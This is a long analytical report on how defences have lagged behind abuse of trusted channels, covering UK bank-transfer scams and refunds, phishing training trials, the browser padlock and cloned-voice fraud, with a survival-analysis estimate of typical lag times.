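The largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee in 2020. Before a customer sends money to a new payee, her bank checks with the receiving bank whether the name she typed matches the account, and warns her if it doesn't. This could have alerted the couple with the builder's invoice if the fraudster's account was in a different name. It would not have helped the man who wanted a motorhome, because a dishonest seller can give the true name on his account. Which? had also pointed out in 2016 that some fraudsters were opening accounts with names very similar to the ones their victims expected.

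There is no good estimate of how much fraud the name check prevented. The slides for Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) list the check as outside the study's scope. Frontier Economics thinks much of its effect probably came before 2023, the study's baseline year, because the biggest banks had used it since 2020. But more firms started using it in October 2023 and October 2024, which may explain some of the fall in fraud that the study attributes to refunds.

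### Compulsory refunds

The regulator settled the new rule in December 2023, and it took effect on 7 October 2024. It works as follows for an ordinary customer:

1. The victim reports the scam to her own bank, normally within 13 months of the payment.
2. The bank decides whether the claim qualifies. It can refuse if she ignored a relevant warning or was otherwise too careless, but not if she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself.
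3. If the claim qualifies, the bank refunds her, usually within five business days. It may keep back up to £100.
4. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

The regulator had planned to make banks refund up to £415,000 per claim, but cut the limit to £85,000 shortly before the requirement took effect. The lower limit still covers more than 99 per cent of qualifying claims in full and over 95 per cent of their value. The reduction matters most to people who lose a house deposit or their life savings. Banks that had signed the old code have voluntarily refunded an average of 37 per cent of the money above the limit.

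Payments to accounts abroad don't qualify for a refund, and payments to a cryptocurrency exchange or between a customer's own accounts usually don't either. A victim may therefore get no refund if the fraudster first persuades her to buy cryptocurrency.

Making the receiving firm pay half was probably the most important change. Members of the voluntary code had already refunded many of their own customers, but hardly any firm had paid for scams that used its accounts to collect the money. In the regulator's 2024 data, smaller payment firms received 34 per cent of the money lost to scams but handled 19 per cent of consumers' Faster Payments by value. At Prepay Technologies, the worst of them, scams accounted for £3,132 of every £1 million that customers received.

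### Did losses fall because of the refunds?

The evaluation compares scams from April to December 2023, before the rule, with scams from October 2024 to September 2025, after it. It leaves out the nine months in between because banks already knew the rule was coming. The loss data came from 19 firms that handle about 95 per cent of Faster Payments, and Frontier Economics scaled the results up to the whole market.

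Some victims take more than a year to realise what has happened, so the study dates each scam by when the victim paid and counts only losses reported within six months. Otherwise, recent scams would look rarer than older ones because some had not yet been reported. The study also allows for the higher losses seen every summer.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | 2023 level | £73 million a year lower | Down about 21% |
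| Loss per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 | Down 36% |
| Scam payments a month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 | Down 12% |
| Share of all losses refunded | 54% | 65% | Up 11 points |

The number of scams fell by about 34,800 a year, which is less than the fall in payments because one scam can involve several payments. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

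The fall in losses is too large to be random monthly variation. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so the study had no comparison group and cannot separate the effect of refunds from that of anything else that changed after 2023. Losses were already 18 per cent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, according to the regulator's 2024 data. That figure covers only the largest banks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 21 per cent, but it suggests that much of the fall came before any bank had to pay refunds. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, as the study assumes, or losses may have been falling anyway.

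The best evidence for an effect comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not reduce them at all. One would expect this if firms were responding to the new cost, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose.

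Part of the pattern could have arisen without the rule. A firm's scam rate can be unusually high for nine months because one gang happens to open accounts there, and it then tends to drop when the gang leaves. Later expansions of name checking also reached firms outside the largest banking groups, where scam rates were often highest. But luck is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five firms.

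Interviews with firms are also consistent with this. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code called compulsory refunds "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review, and the firm began holding back risky payments and watching incoming money more closely. A code member that had already been refunding its customers said the rule had sped up some improvements but had not "fundamentally led us down a different path". The refund rule probably reduced losses, especially by changing what receiving firms did, but the study can't show that it accounts for the full £73 million.

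UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported more APP scam claims in 2025, which seems to contradict these findings. But many of those claims concern payments made before the rule, because UK Finance counts a claim when the bank closes it and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to come forward. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and dated the other claims by when victims made them, the two sources broadly agreed. The study therefore provides little evidence about investment scams, which made up a quarter of the money lost in 2024.

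### Who gets refunds now

The refund rate depends on which losses are counted. The 65 per cent covers nearly all confirmed scams, including many that the rule excludes. When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the evaluation, it said that firms were refunding 97 per cent for claims within the rule's scope, but it didn't explain how it calculated that figure. Its regularly updated figures show a lower rate of 88 per cent by value, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The 88 per cent probably slightly understates compliance, because the total used to calculate it includes sums that banks don't have to refund, such as losses above £85,000.

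Refunds still vary between firms, which returned anywhere from 21 to 94 per cent of all losses after the rule began. Some of that spread comes from differences in how firms keep records and how many excluded scams they count. But firms also judge similar cases differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that reason.

### Where the fraud may have gone

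Losses to APP scams paid into foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. The refund rule doesn't apply to these payments, and most people interviewed for the evaluation thought fraudsters were moving to routes it didn't cover. The £39 million increase is more than half the measured fall in domestic losses.

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. This growth is weaker evidence of displacement, because it began in 2023 and cryptocurrency scams were increasing for other reasons. The evaluation's figures for domestic losses already include many of these payments, so subtracting them separately would count them twice.

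Displacement makes a large difference to whether the policy was worth its cost:

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured domestic losses | +73 |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit before displacement** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims report late | +18 |
| Rise in scams paid to foreign accounts | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

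This calculation excludes refunds because they move money from banks to customers without changing the total loss. Banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount, so their total refunds stayed about the same.

Frontier Economics still thinks the true net benefit is probably positive, because online payments and AI tools for fraudsters would otherwise have pushed losses up. That is reasonable, but it could not measure the increase. The last line also makes the pessimistic assumption that the refund rule caused the entire rise in foreign scams, while crediting the rule with the entire domestic fall is optimistic. On these figures, the rule roughly breaks even financially. The case for it as protection for victims is stronger, because they gain about £73 million a year (coincidentally the same figure), with £39 million from higher refunds and £34 million from avoided losses that nobody would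 have refunded.

Several interviewees also complained that the rule puts all the cost on payment firms. In the regulator's earlier data, 69 per cent of scams began on online platforms and accounted for 30 per cent of the losses. Another 12 per cent of scams began with calls or texts. A social network that carries a fraudulent advertisement pays nothing under the refund rule. If Which? is right, the network therefore has less reason than a bank to look for the fraudster.

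### Do refunds make people careless?

Banks have often objected that people who expect a refund will take less care, and the regulator gave the same reason when it declined to act in 2016. Which? replied that customers had been bearing the whole loss for years and were still falling for scams. Ms L had done what banks advise and called the number on her card. It isn't clear how the threat of losing her money could have made her more careful.

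The figures since 2024 show no sign of widespread carelessness. Banks rejected 3 per cent of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. They rejected only 0.2 per cent of claims because the supposed victim was lying. Carelessness and false claims could both be more common than these figures suggest. Banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness was hard to establish even when they suspected it, and a few thought that false claims had increased.

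A bigger weakness in this evidence is that few consumers knew about the rule. The regulator's survey found that only 24 per cent were aware of it in January 2025, three months after it took effect. Someone who has never heard of the refund can't have become careless because of it. Frontier Economics reasonably cites the low awareness as a reason to think that changes in claiming did not distort its results. But it also means that the first year was a weak test of whether refunds make people careless, and behaviour could change as more people learn that they are likely to get their money back.

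The increase in low-value scams during 2025 is not clear evidence of this. People may take the least care over small purchases, but refunds protect those purchases least, because a bank can keep the first £100 of a claim. The study suggests that fraudsters may also have been asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

The voluntary code provides evidence over a longer period. Average losses on transactions it covered were a little over a quarter of those on other transactions, even though its members refunded far more. If refunds made customers much more careless, we would expect losses under the code to be higher. The comparison is rough, because the members included most of the big banks, which already had better fraud controls. Still, it suggests that any added carelessness had a small effect compared with the banks' own controls.

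### Eight, twelve or sixteen years

The regulator's 2016 reply cites an ombudsman's decision of November 2012 that held a receiving bank liable. The bank had let its customer move large sums out of his account after identifying another incoming transfer as a security risk. The reply also cites older court cases about fraud, but this decision is its earliest example of an APP scam from after Faster Payments opened, so this report treats it as the first documented abuse. The lags below are rounded to the nearest year.

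| Step | From launch in May 2008 | From the November 2012 decision | From the September 2016 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary refund code, May 2019 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Name checking at the largest banks, 2020 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Compulsory refunds, October 2024 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The 12-year figure is the one to compare with the other episodes, but it is probably too short, because someone had almost certainly lost money to such a scam through Faster Payments before 2012. Banks published no count of APP scams until after the complaint. The eight-year period from the complaint is easier to date, and it shows how long the change took after a national consumer body had described the problem and proposed a rule much like the final one. Throughout that period, banks could choose whether to join a refund scheme.

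Compulsory refunds also differ from a technical repair because they compensate victims without necessarily preventing fraud. Consumers still sent about £350 million to fraudsters through Faster Payments in 2025. Most victims now get their money back, but making the payment system safe will take much longer.

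## Changing what users do: padlocks, phishing training and cloned voices

A bank customer who recognises a scam doesn't need a refund. For about thirty years, companies and governments have tried to teach people which emails, websites and calls to distrust. People do learn, but the best experiments suggest that the lessons protect them only a little. Some advice also kept circulating after criminals had made it useless.

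### Why people believe, and how they learn not to

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that lies succeed because people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Usually the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. He thinks this is mostly good, because most people are honest most of the time and communication needs some trust to work.

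Suppose that 98 of every 100 calls that seem to come from a bank are genuine. A customer who believes all of them is right 98 times. If she judges each caller by his manner instead, she will probably do much worse. *The Brunswik Lens Model* cites a meta-analysis which found that people trying to tell lies from truths are right about 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At that rate she would misjudge 46 of the 100 calls and often hang up on her own bank. Believing every caller is more accurate, but either of the two false calls could cost her all her savings.

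Making people generally more suspicious may not help. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that participants judged both truths and lies less accurately after the researchers had made them distrustful. Stel's team had suggested that distrustful people rely more on false ideas about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds this implausible, because most behaviours wrongly associated with lying are uninformative, and relying on them should not make judgements worse than chance. He expects careful thought to help when the message itself contains evidence, such as an account number that doesn't match the last invoice. On either view, people who are told to be on their guard also need to know what to check.

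*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes that people learn what to check by gradually building up knowledge of what persuaders want and which tactics they use. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) explains that recognising a tactic changes what the message means to them. For example, someone who has seen the trick before reads "Your account will close in one hour" as a sign of fraud rather than a real deadline.

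This knowledge grows with age and exposure, but it may not carry over to a new medium. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of choosing a restaurant, where people may draw on different knowledge when they use the review site Yelp than when they ask in conversation. Someone who deletes every email about a locked account may therefore believe the same story on the phone. Neither theory predicts how many years the learning takes, but together they suggest that it starts late because most people using a newly trusted channel have not yet encountered the tactics that would make them suspicious.

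### The padlock

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read or change the data. Banks and safety campaigns told people to look for the padlock before typing a password. This was reasonable advice when HTTPS was rare, because a site needs a digital certificate to use it and few fraudsters went to the trouble of getting one. But a certificate for northbank-alerts.example shows only that the visitor has reached that address, not that North Bank owns it.

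From about 2016 anyone could get a certificate free and within minutes. The security company PhishLabs tracked how many phishing sites used HTTPS:

| Period | Phishing sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2017 | About 25% |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 74% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 84% |

A padlock works as evidence in the same way as a word in Graham's spam filter. It multiplies the odds of phishing by the share of phishing sites that have one, divided by the share of genuine sites that do. Suppose 95 per cent of genuine login pages had a padlock from 2017 to 2020. Seeing one in 2017 cut the odds of phishing by about three-quarters (25 divided by 95 is 0.26), but by the end of 2020 it cut them by only 12 per cent. A missing padlock still more than tripled the odds.

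In June 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. Two years later, only 11 per cent of the web users Google surveyed understood the icon's limited meaning, according to Vumetric's *Chrome's HTTPS padlock heads to Google Graveyard* (2023). Some of the other 89 per cent may have had no idea what the padlock meant, rather than thinking it marked an honest site. The survey didn't measure behaviour, so it can't show how many respondents typed a password into a fake site because of the icon.

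In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that its Chrome browser would drop the padlock icon, which it called "a remnant of an era where HTTPS was uncommon" (quoted in Chrome Unboxed). The replacement looks like a pair of sliders, and Google chose it partly because it does not imply "trustworthy", according to the security researcher Scott Helme in *It's been a really long time coming*. The change reached desktop computers with Chrome 117 in September 2023. TechSpot notes that Chrome still warns users when a connection is not secure, so the browser does by default the part of the old advice that still worked, checking that the connection is secure.

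Chrome retired the padlock icon five years after it had appeared on half of phishing sites, but people may keep looking for it. Google could change the icon for all its users in one release but had no comparable way to change what they had learned. People who trust padlocks rarely see that trust fail, because nearly all the sites they visit are genuine. The advice to look for a padlock also remains in old leaflets and training slides that nobody has a strong reason to correct.

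### Knowing, intending and doing

Google's survey measures what people know. Other surveys record what people say they would do, such as ring back before paying. Protection depends on what they actually do, and people who know the right answer may still click a phishing link when they are busy.

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies of security training. They express the results as $d$, the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) by which training raised the average score.

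| What the studies measured | Effect of training ($d$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Training clearly improves what people know. Its effect on behaviour seems to be about a third as large, and the interval includes both zero and 0.80, a large effect. The behaviour studies therefore don't settle whether training changes behaviour, and Prümmer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that current training shows a "clear inability" to do so. Large field experiments can estimate the effect more precisely.

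### Testing phishing training on hospital staff

In embedded training, an employer sends staff a fake phishing email and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. It covered 19,789 employees, who each received one fake email a month in eight months of 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950, which differed in what people saw after clicking:

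- an error page with no mention of phishing (the control group)
- a page of general tips
- an interactive exercise with general questions
- a page of tips about the email they had just clicked on
- an interactive exercise about that email

People in the four trained groups clicked less often, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. After allowing for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower than the control group's (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 per cent). So the training worked, but the choice of email made far more difference:

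| Story in the email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

In the first month, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked on a link in a phishing email. By the eighth month, 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked in any of the first seven emails.

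An attacker may need only one person to click. If 20 employees each have a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a phishing email, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers this to 82 per cent.

The effect is small partly because only people who click see the lesson. When the second month's email arrived, about 90 per cent of the people in the trained groups had never seen a lesson. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of the whole programme, which is what an employer pays for. The effect on people who saw a lesson could be larger.

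Most of those people also ignored the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who had started one but not finished. They may just have been more careful. Ho and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the difference, because employees who completed a page of tips did no better than those who left early. But answering every question in an exercise takes more effort than pressing a button at the bottom of a page, so people who finished an exercise may already have been more careful than those who finished a page of tips.

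The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. Ho and colleagues conclude that the course gave no clear protection. Because the trial had no group that had never taken the course, this conclusion assumes that training fades. A lesson that people never forgot would produce the same result. Earlier studies do suggest fading, with quiz scores returning to their old level after four or five months, so the conclusion is probably right.

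### Why another study found that failures halved

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much better result. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group through 2024. The employees received about one fake phishing email a month, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last three months.

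The study had no untrained group, so it can't show what would have happened without the courses. The emails changed from month to month, and their success rates over the year ranged from zero to 36 per cent, so emails that were easier to spot in the autumn could have caused part of the decline. Staff may also have become more careful because they knew that tests were coming. In San Diego, the control group received the same emails as everyone else, which removed most of these problems.

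Tóth and colleagues also conclude that people who failed once and took the course were 70 per cent less likely to fail again. But this figure seems to come from the roughly 70 per cent of people who failed once and did not fail again. Most of them would not have failed again even without the course. If everyone had received ten emails and had a 5.1 per cent chance of failing each one, the study's average, about 41 per cent of people would have failed at least once and 9 per cent at least twice. Without any training, 78 per cent of those who failed would therefore have failed only once.

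New employees provide better evidence of learning. During hiring periods they made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. All of them had already passed an introductory course, so their colleagues probably did better because they had more practice or knew what the company's real emails looked like.

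The other obvious difference between the studies is that staff in San Diego could close the lesson. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned people to lectures, to lectures with interactive exercises, or to no training until after the test, then sent each person one fake email within three months. Neither form of training had a significant effect on how many people clicked or how many reported the email. Harder emails roughly doubled the click rate, from 7 to 15 per cent. The control group was small because the firm had to train most of its staff that year, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, making training compulsory is unlikely to halve failures on its own.

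Training may sometimes even do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 14,000 participating employees. Among those offered voluntary lessons, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 among those who were not. A later study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found signs that training can make employees overconfident. It also found a small benefit, but Ho and colleagues point out that an email warning of consequences for failing again worked just as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

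Some people also click more than others whatever they are taught. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for those who had not. The researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 points. Lasting differences between people explain most of the 11-point gap at the lower figure, but only about a third at the higher one. Where such differences matter, an employer may do more good by giving frequent clickers stronger technical protection than by repeating the lesson.

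Reporting is a more promising habit, because one alert employee can protect the others. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.8 per cent reported the fake email and 7.2 per cent clicked. Rozema and Davis found that somebody reported a fake email before anybody clicked in 36 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the training and the difficulty of the email. Reporting helps only if the security team quickly removes the email from other inboxes, but it doesn't require everyone to learn to spot phishing.

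### Cloned voices

A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling. AI software can now imitate a person from a recording of 15 seconds or less, according to StaySafeOnline, the website of the National Cybersecurity Alliance. In the first widely reported fraud of this kind, in March 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a call he believed came from his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software.

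People are poor at recognising cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners real and cloned recordings. The listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI about 60 per cent of the time. The test conditions were favourable because participants knew that some voices might be fake, whereas a parent who hears her son crying on the phone has no such warning.

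Surveys are less useful because they show what people believe about such calls. In a survey by Hiya, which sells call protection, a quarter of Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year, and 24 per cent said they couldn't tell the difference (reported by WeLiveSecurity). The first figure misses calls that fooled people completely and may include calls from humans who sounded odd. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of 1,133 American adults that February, found that among people who had seen scam attempts, 21 per cent of those aged 60 or over had encountered one that impersonated a friend or relative, compared with 6 per cent of those under 30. It too records what people noticed, and it covers texts and emails as well as calls.

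Reported losses from family-emergency calls are still fairly small. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, according to DFN's *AI Voice Cloning*. "Distress scams", which include calls in a relative's cloned voice, accounted for a little over $5 million. Only 15 per cent of the scam victims in the AP-NORC poll had told federal law enforcement. If only 15 per cent of distress-scam losses were reported, the real figure would be about $33 million, though people probably report large losses more often than small ones.

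### A ruling in 18 days

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls telling them, in President Biden's cloned voice, to stay at home. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with its highest caller-ID rating. The FCC released a ruling on AI voices 18 days later, on 8 February, and it took effect immediately.

The agency could act quickly because it didn't need a new law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that a voice made by AI counts as artificial. The agency had also begun work earlier, opening an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial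 Intelligence* (2024).

The FCC (2024) announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives a narrower reading, which the text of the ruling supports. Companies may still use AI voices under the same restrictions as recorded ones, generally with the recipient's prior consent. The ruling gave state attorneys general another way to pursue illegal callers, but cloning a voice to steal money was already fraud. Such callers, like those who fake caller ID, are often abroad or hard to find. The FCC acted quickly, but there is little reason to think the ruling made families much safer from fake calls for help.

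### Code words and ringing back

The usual advice to families is to agree on a secret word and ask for it when a relative calls in urgent need of money. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, one of the magazine's editors describes choosing a word from a family story with her parents and sister, and hopes they will remember it if they ever need it. There seems to be no reliable figure from 2025 or 2026 for how many households have a code word, or how many companies insist on calling back before they pay. Even a good survey of households would not show how many families would remember to ask for the word during a call.

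Truth-default theory may explain why that is likely. A person asks for the code word only if it occurs to her that the caller might be an impostor, and a familiar voice in distress makes her less likely to think of that. A company can avoid the problem by requiring the check for certain types of request. If the accounts department rings a known number before every change of bank details, the clerk doesn't have to suspect anything. She should use a different phone, because a fraudster can stay on the line, as the one who robbed Ms L did. The rule delays honest payments a little, and it works only if the boss accepts that it applies to his requests too.

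The table gives the lags for all three cases. The phishing row starts with the attacks on AOL members.

| From | To | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of phishing sites have a padlock (2018) | Chrome drops the icon (2023) | 5 |
| First large-scale phishing (about 1995) | Most people reliably avoid it (not by 2023) | More than 28 |
| First reported cloned-voice fraud (2019) | FCC ruling (2024) | 5 |
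| First reported cloned-voice fraud (2019) | Code words or ringing back in general use (no date) | Unknown |

The phishing row is right-censored because it has no end date yet, and it may never get one. Fraudsters keep inventing new stories, and every year people who have never seen the old ones start jobs, open accounts and get their first phones.

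## Estimating the lag from past episodes

The episodes suggest a typical lag of about 17 to 20 years from the first documented abuse to a default or compulsory defence, though ten cases are too few to rule out a typical lag as short as 12 years or as long as 29. At the short extreme, Zoom changed its defaults about five weeks after American universities moved their classes online. At the long extreme, people have been falling for phishing for 31 years.

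Each lag below ends when the defence began to protect a large share of ordinary users by default. The ranges come from using other reasonable dates.

| Episode | Years to a default or compulsory defence | Range | From that defence to a measured fall in abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom meetings | 0.1 | 2 to 5 weeks | Not measured |
| AutoRun | 10 | 8 to 10 or more | About 3 months |
| Bank-transfer scams | 12 | 8 to 16 | Within a year, but losses were already falling |
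| SQL injection | 15 | 10 to 20 | No reliable series |
| Caller ID | 17 | 17, or still open after 22 | Up to 3 years |
| Telephone tones | 20 | 15 to 30 | Not measured |
| Office macros | 27 | 27 to 28 | Fall began before the default |
| Email | 29 | 27 to 29 | Within a year, for unauthenticated mail |
| Cloned voices | Open after 7 | – | – |
| Phishing (users' habits) | Open after 31 | – | – |

The telephone lag is measured from 1961, the date of an FBI file on Ralph Barclay's arrest. AT&T opened its separate signalling channel on a single route in 1976. *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982) reports that by the end of 1981 the channel connected more than 160 long-distance exchanges and served over 400,000 trunks. That makes 1981 a fairer date for when the defence was in general use. The 30-year figure runs from the first known phreak, in the mid-1950s, to about 1985, when AT&T expected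 to have converted most of the network.

The lag for SQL injection has no single end date because the defence spread with web frameworks during the 2010s, so the table uses the middle of that decade. For bank transfers, the low figure uses the 2020 name check as the defence, and the high figure starts from the launch of Faster Payments.

The table omits the telegraph and the browser padlock because neither the French law of 1837 nor Chrome's new icon blocked the abuse.

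The evidence in the last column is much weaker than in the first. Only AutoRun has a fairly clean figure. Attackers began to stop using macros before Microsoft's block was fully in force, and the email figure counts unauthenticated messages rather than frauds. Kleinfield (1978) reported in *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* that AT&T's losses from toll fraud reached a record in 1977, the year after the new channel opened. Those losses included false credit card numbers, which the channel could not stop, so they don't show that it failed. One fairly clean figure is not enough to estimate a typical second lag, so the estimates that follow cover only the first.

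### Learning from other cases

A forecaster can predict how long a channel will stay exposed by studying the channel itself, including the plans of the people repairing it, or by finding out how long similar repairs took elsewhere. Psychologists call the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because people who take it treat their problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases.

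*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Daniel Kahneman's career. Kahneman was helping a team of academics and teachers write a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and the members wrote down estimates of 18 to 30 months for finishing it. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He said that about 40 per cent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

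The forecast based on other teams' experience was very accurate, but Kahneman calls that "surely a fluke" in McKinsey Quarterly. He says a well-chosen set of past cases shows only roughly where the answer lies.

Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large building projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting:

1. Choose a set of similar past cases (the reference class). It must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
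2. Work out how the outcomes of those cases were distributed.
3. Compare the new case with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Transport planners can base their forecasts on many finished projects. Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts for railways were wrong by 44.7 per cent on average and had not improved in 70 years. Britain's transport department adopted his method, reference class forecasting, in 2004. The method is much harder to apply to newly trusted channels because they have no agreed list of past cases. Flyvbjerg warns that a good reference class is difficult to find for unfamiliar technologies.

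The inside view is sometimes right. Kleinfield wrote in 1978 that the new signalling channel would make blue-box calls almost impossible in much of the country by 1981. That was a reasonable forecast for the busiest routes, since the channel had reached 400,000 trunks by then. But the last tone-controlled trunks in the continental United States survived until 2006, and a schedule for the main network did not indicate that they would last so long.

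### The median and the cases that have not ended

The eight closed cases have a mean lag of 16.3 years and a median of 16, so it makes little difference now which one we use. It would matter a lot if a very long case closed. If people finally learned to avoid phishing in 2095, a century after the attacks on AOL, the mean of the nine closed cases would jump to about 26 years, but the median would be 17. Lags are prone to this kind of skew because they can't be shorter than zero but have no upper limit. The median is also more practical because we can often find it before the longest cases have ended.

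Leaving out the open cases, where norms have not yet caught up, would make the lag look too short. If Kahneman's expert had said only that similar teams took seven to ten years to finish, he would have left out the two in five that never finished. Counting open cases as if they ended today would also be wrong, because it would give cloned voices a lag of seven years when we know only that it is at least seven.

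Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a solution in 1958, and medical researchers now use it to study how long patients survive. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of cases still open after $t$ years. At each lag $t_i$ at which a case closes, $d_i$ is the number of cases that close and $n_i$ is the number still open just before. An unfinished (right-censored) case counts in $n$ for as long as we have observed it, but never in $d$, as *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains.

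Ten cases are open at the start. Zoom closes first, so the estimated share still open falls to 9/10, or 0.90. Cloned voices drops out at seven years, still open, so eight cases remain under observation when AutoRun closes at ten years. The estimate becomes 0.90 × 7/8, or 0.79. The third and fourth columns below give the full calculation, and the last two repeat it with caller ID still open after 22 years.

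| Years | Case that closes | Cases open just before | Share still open | Cases open just before (caller ID open) | Share still open (caller ID open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Zoom | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | AutoRun | 8 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 12 | Bank transfers | 7 | 0.68 | 7 | 0.68 |
| 15 | SQL injection | 6 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.56 |
| 17 | Caller ID | 5 | **0.45** | – | 0.56 |
| 20 | Telephone tones | 4 | 0.34 | 5 | **0.45** |
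| 27 | Office macros | 3 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 29 | Email | 2 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.15 |

The median is the first lag at which the share falls to half or below. It is 17 years if the caller-ID case closed in 2021, when large phone companies had to start signing calls, and 20 if the case is still open. Counting it as open probably reflects actual protection better, because so many calls still arrive unsigned. But counting it as closed is consistent with the table's treatment of email, which counts as closed although fraudsters can still authenticate their own domains.

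### How much ten cases can show

Removing any one of the shortest case (Zoom), the longest closed case (email) or the longest open case (phishing) leaves the median at 17 years, although without Zoom the share only just reaches half. The mean of the closed cases is less stable, rising to 18.6 years without Zoom and falling to 14.4 without email.

The cases near the middle matter more. Without AutoRun, for example, the median rises to 20 because one fewer case closed early. Adding the telegraph at 3 years and the padlock at 5 would lower it to 15.

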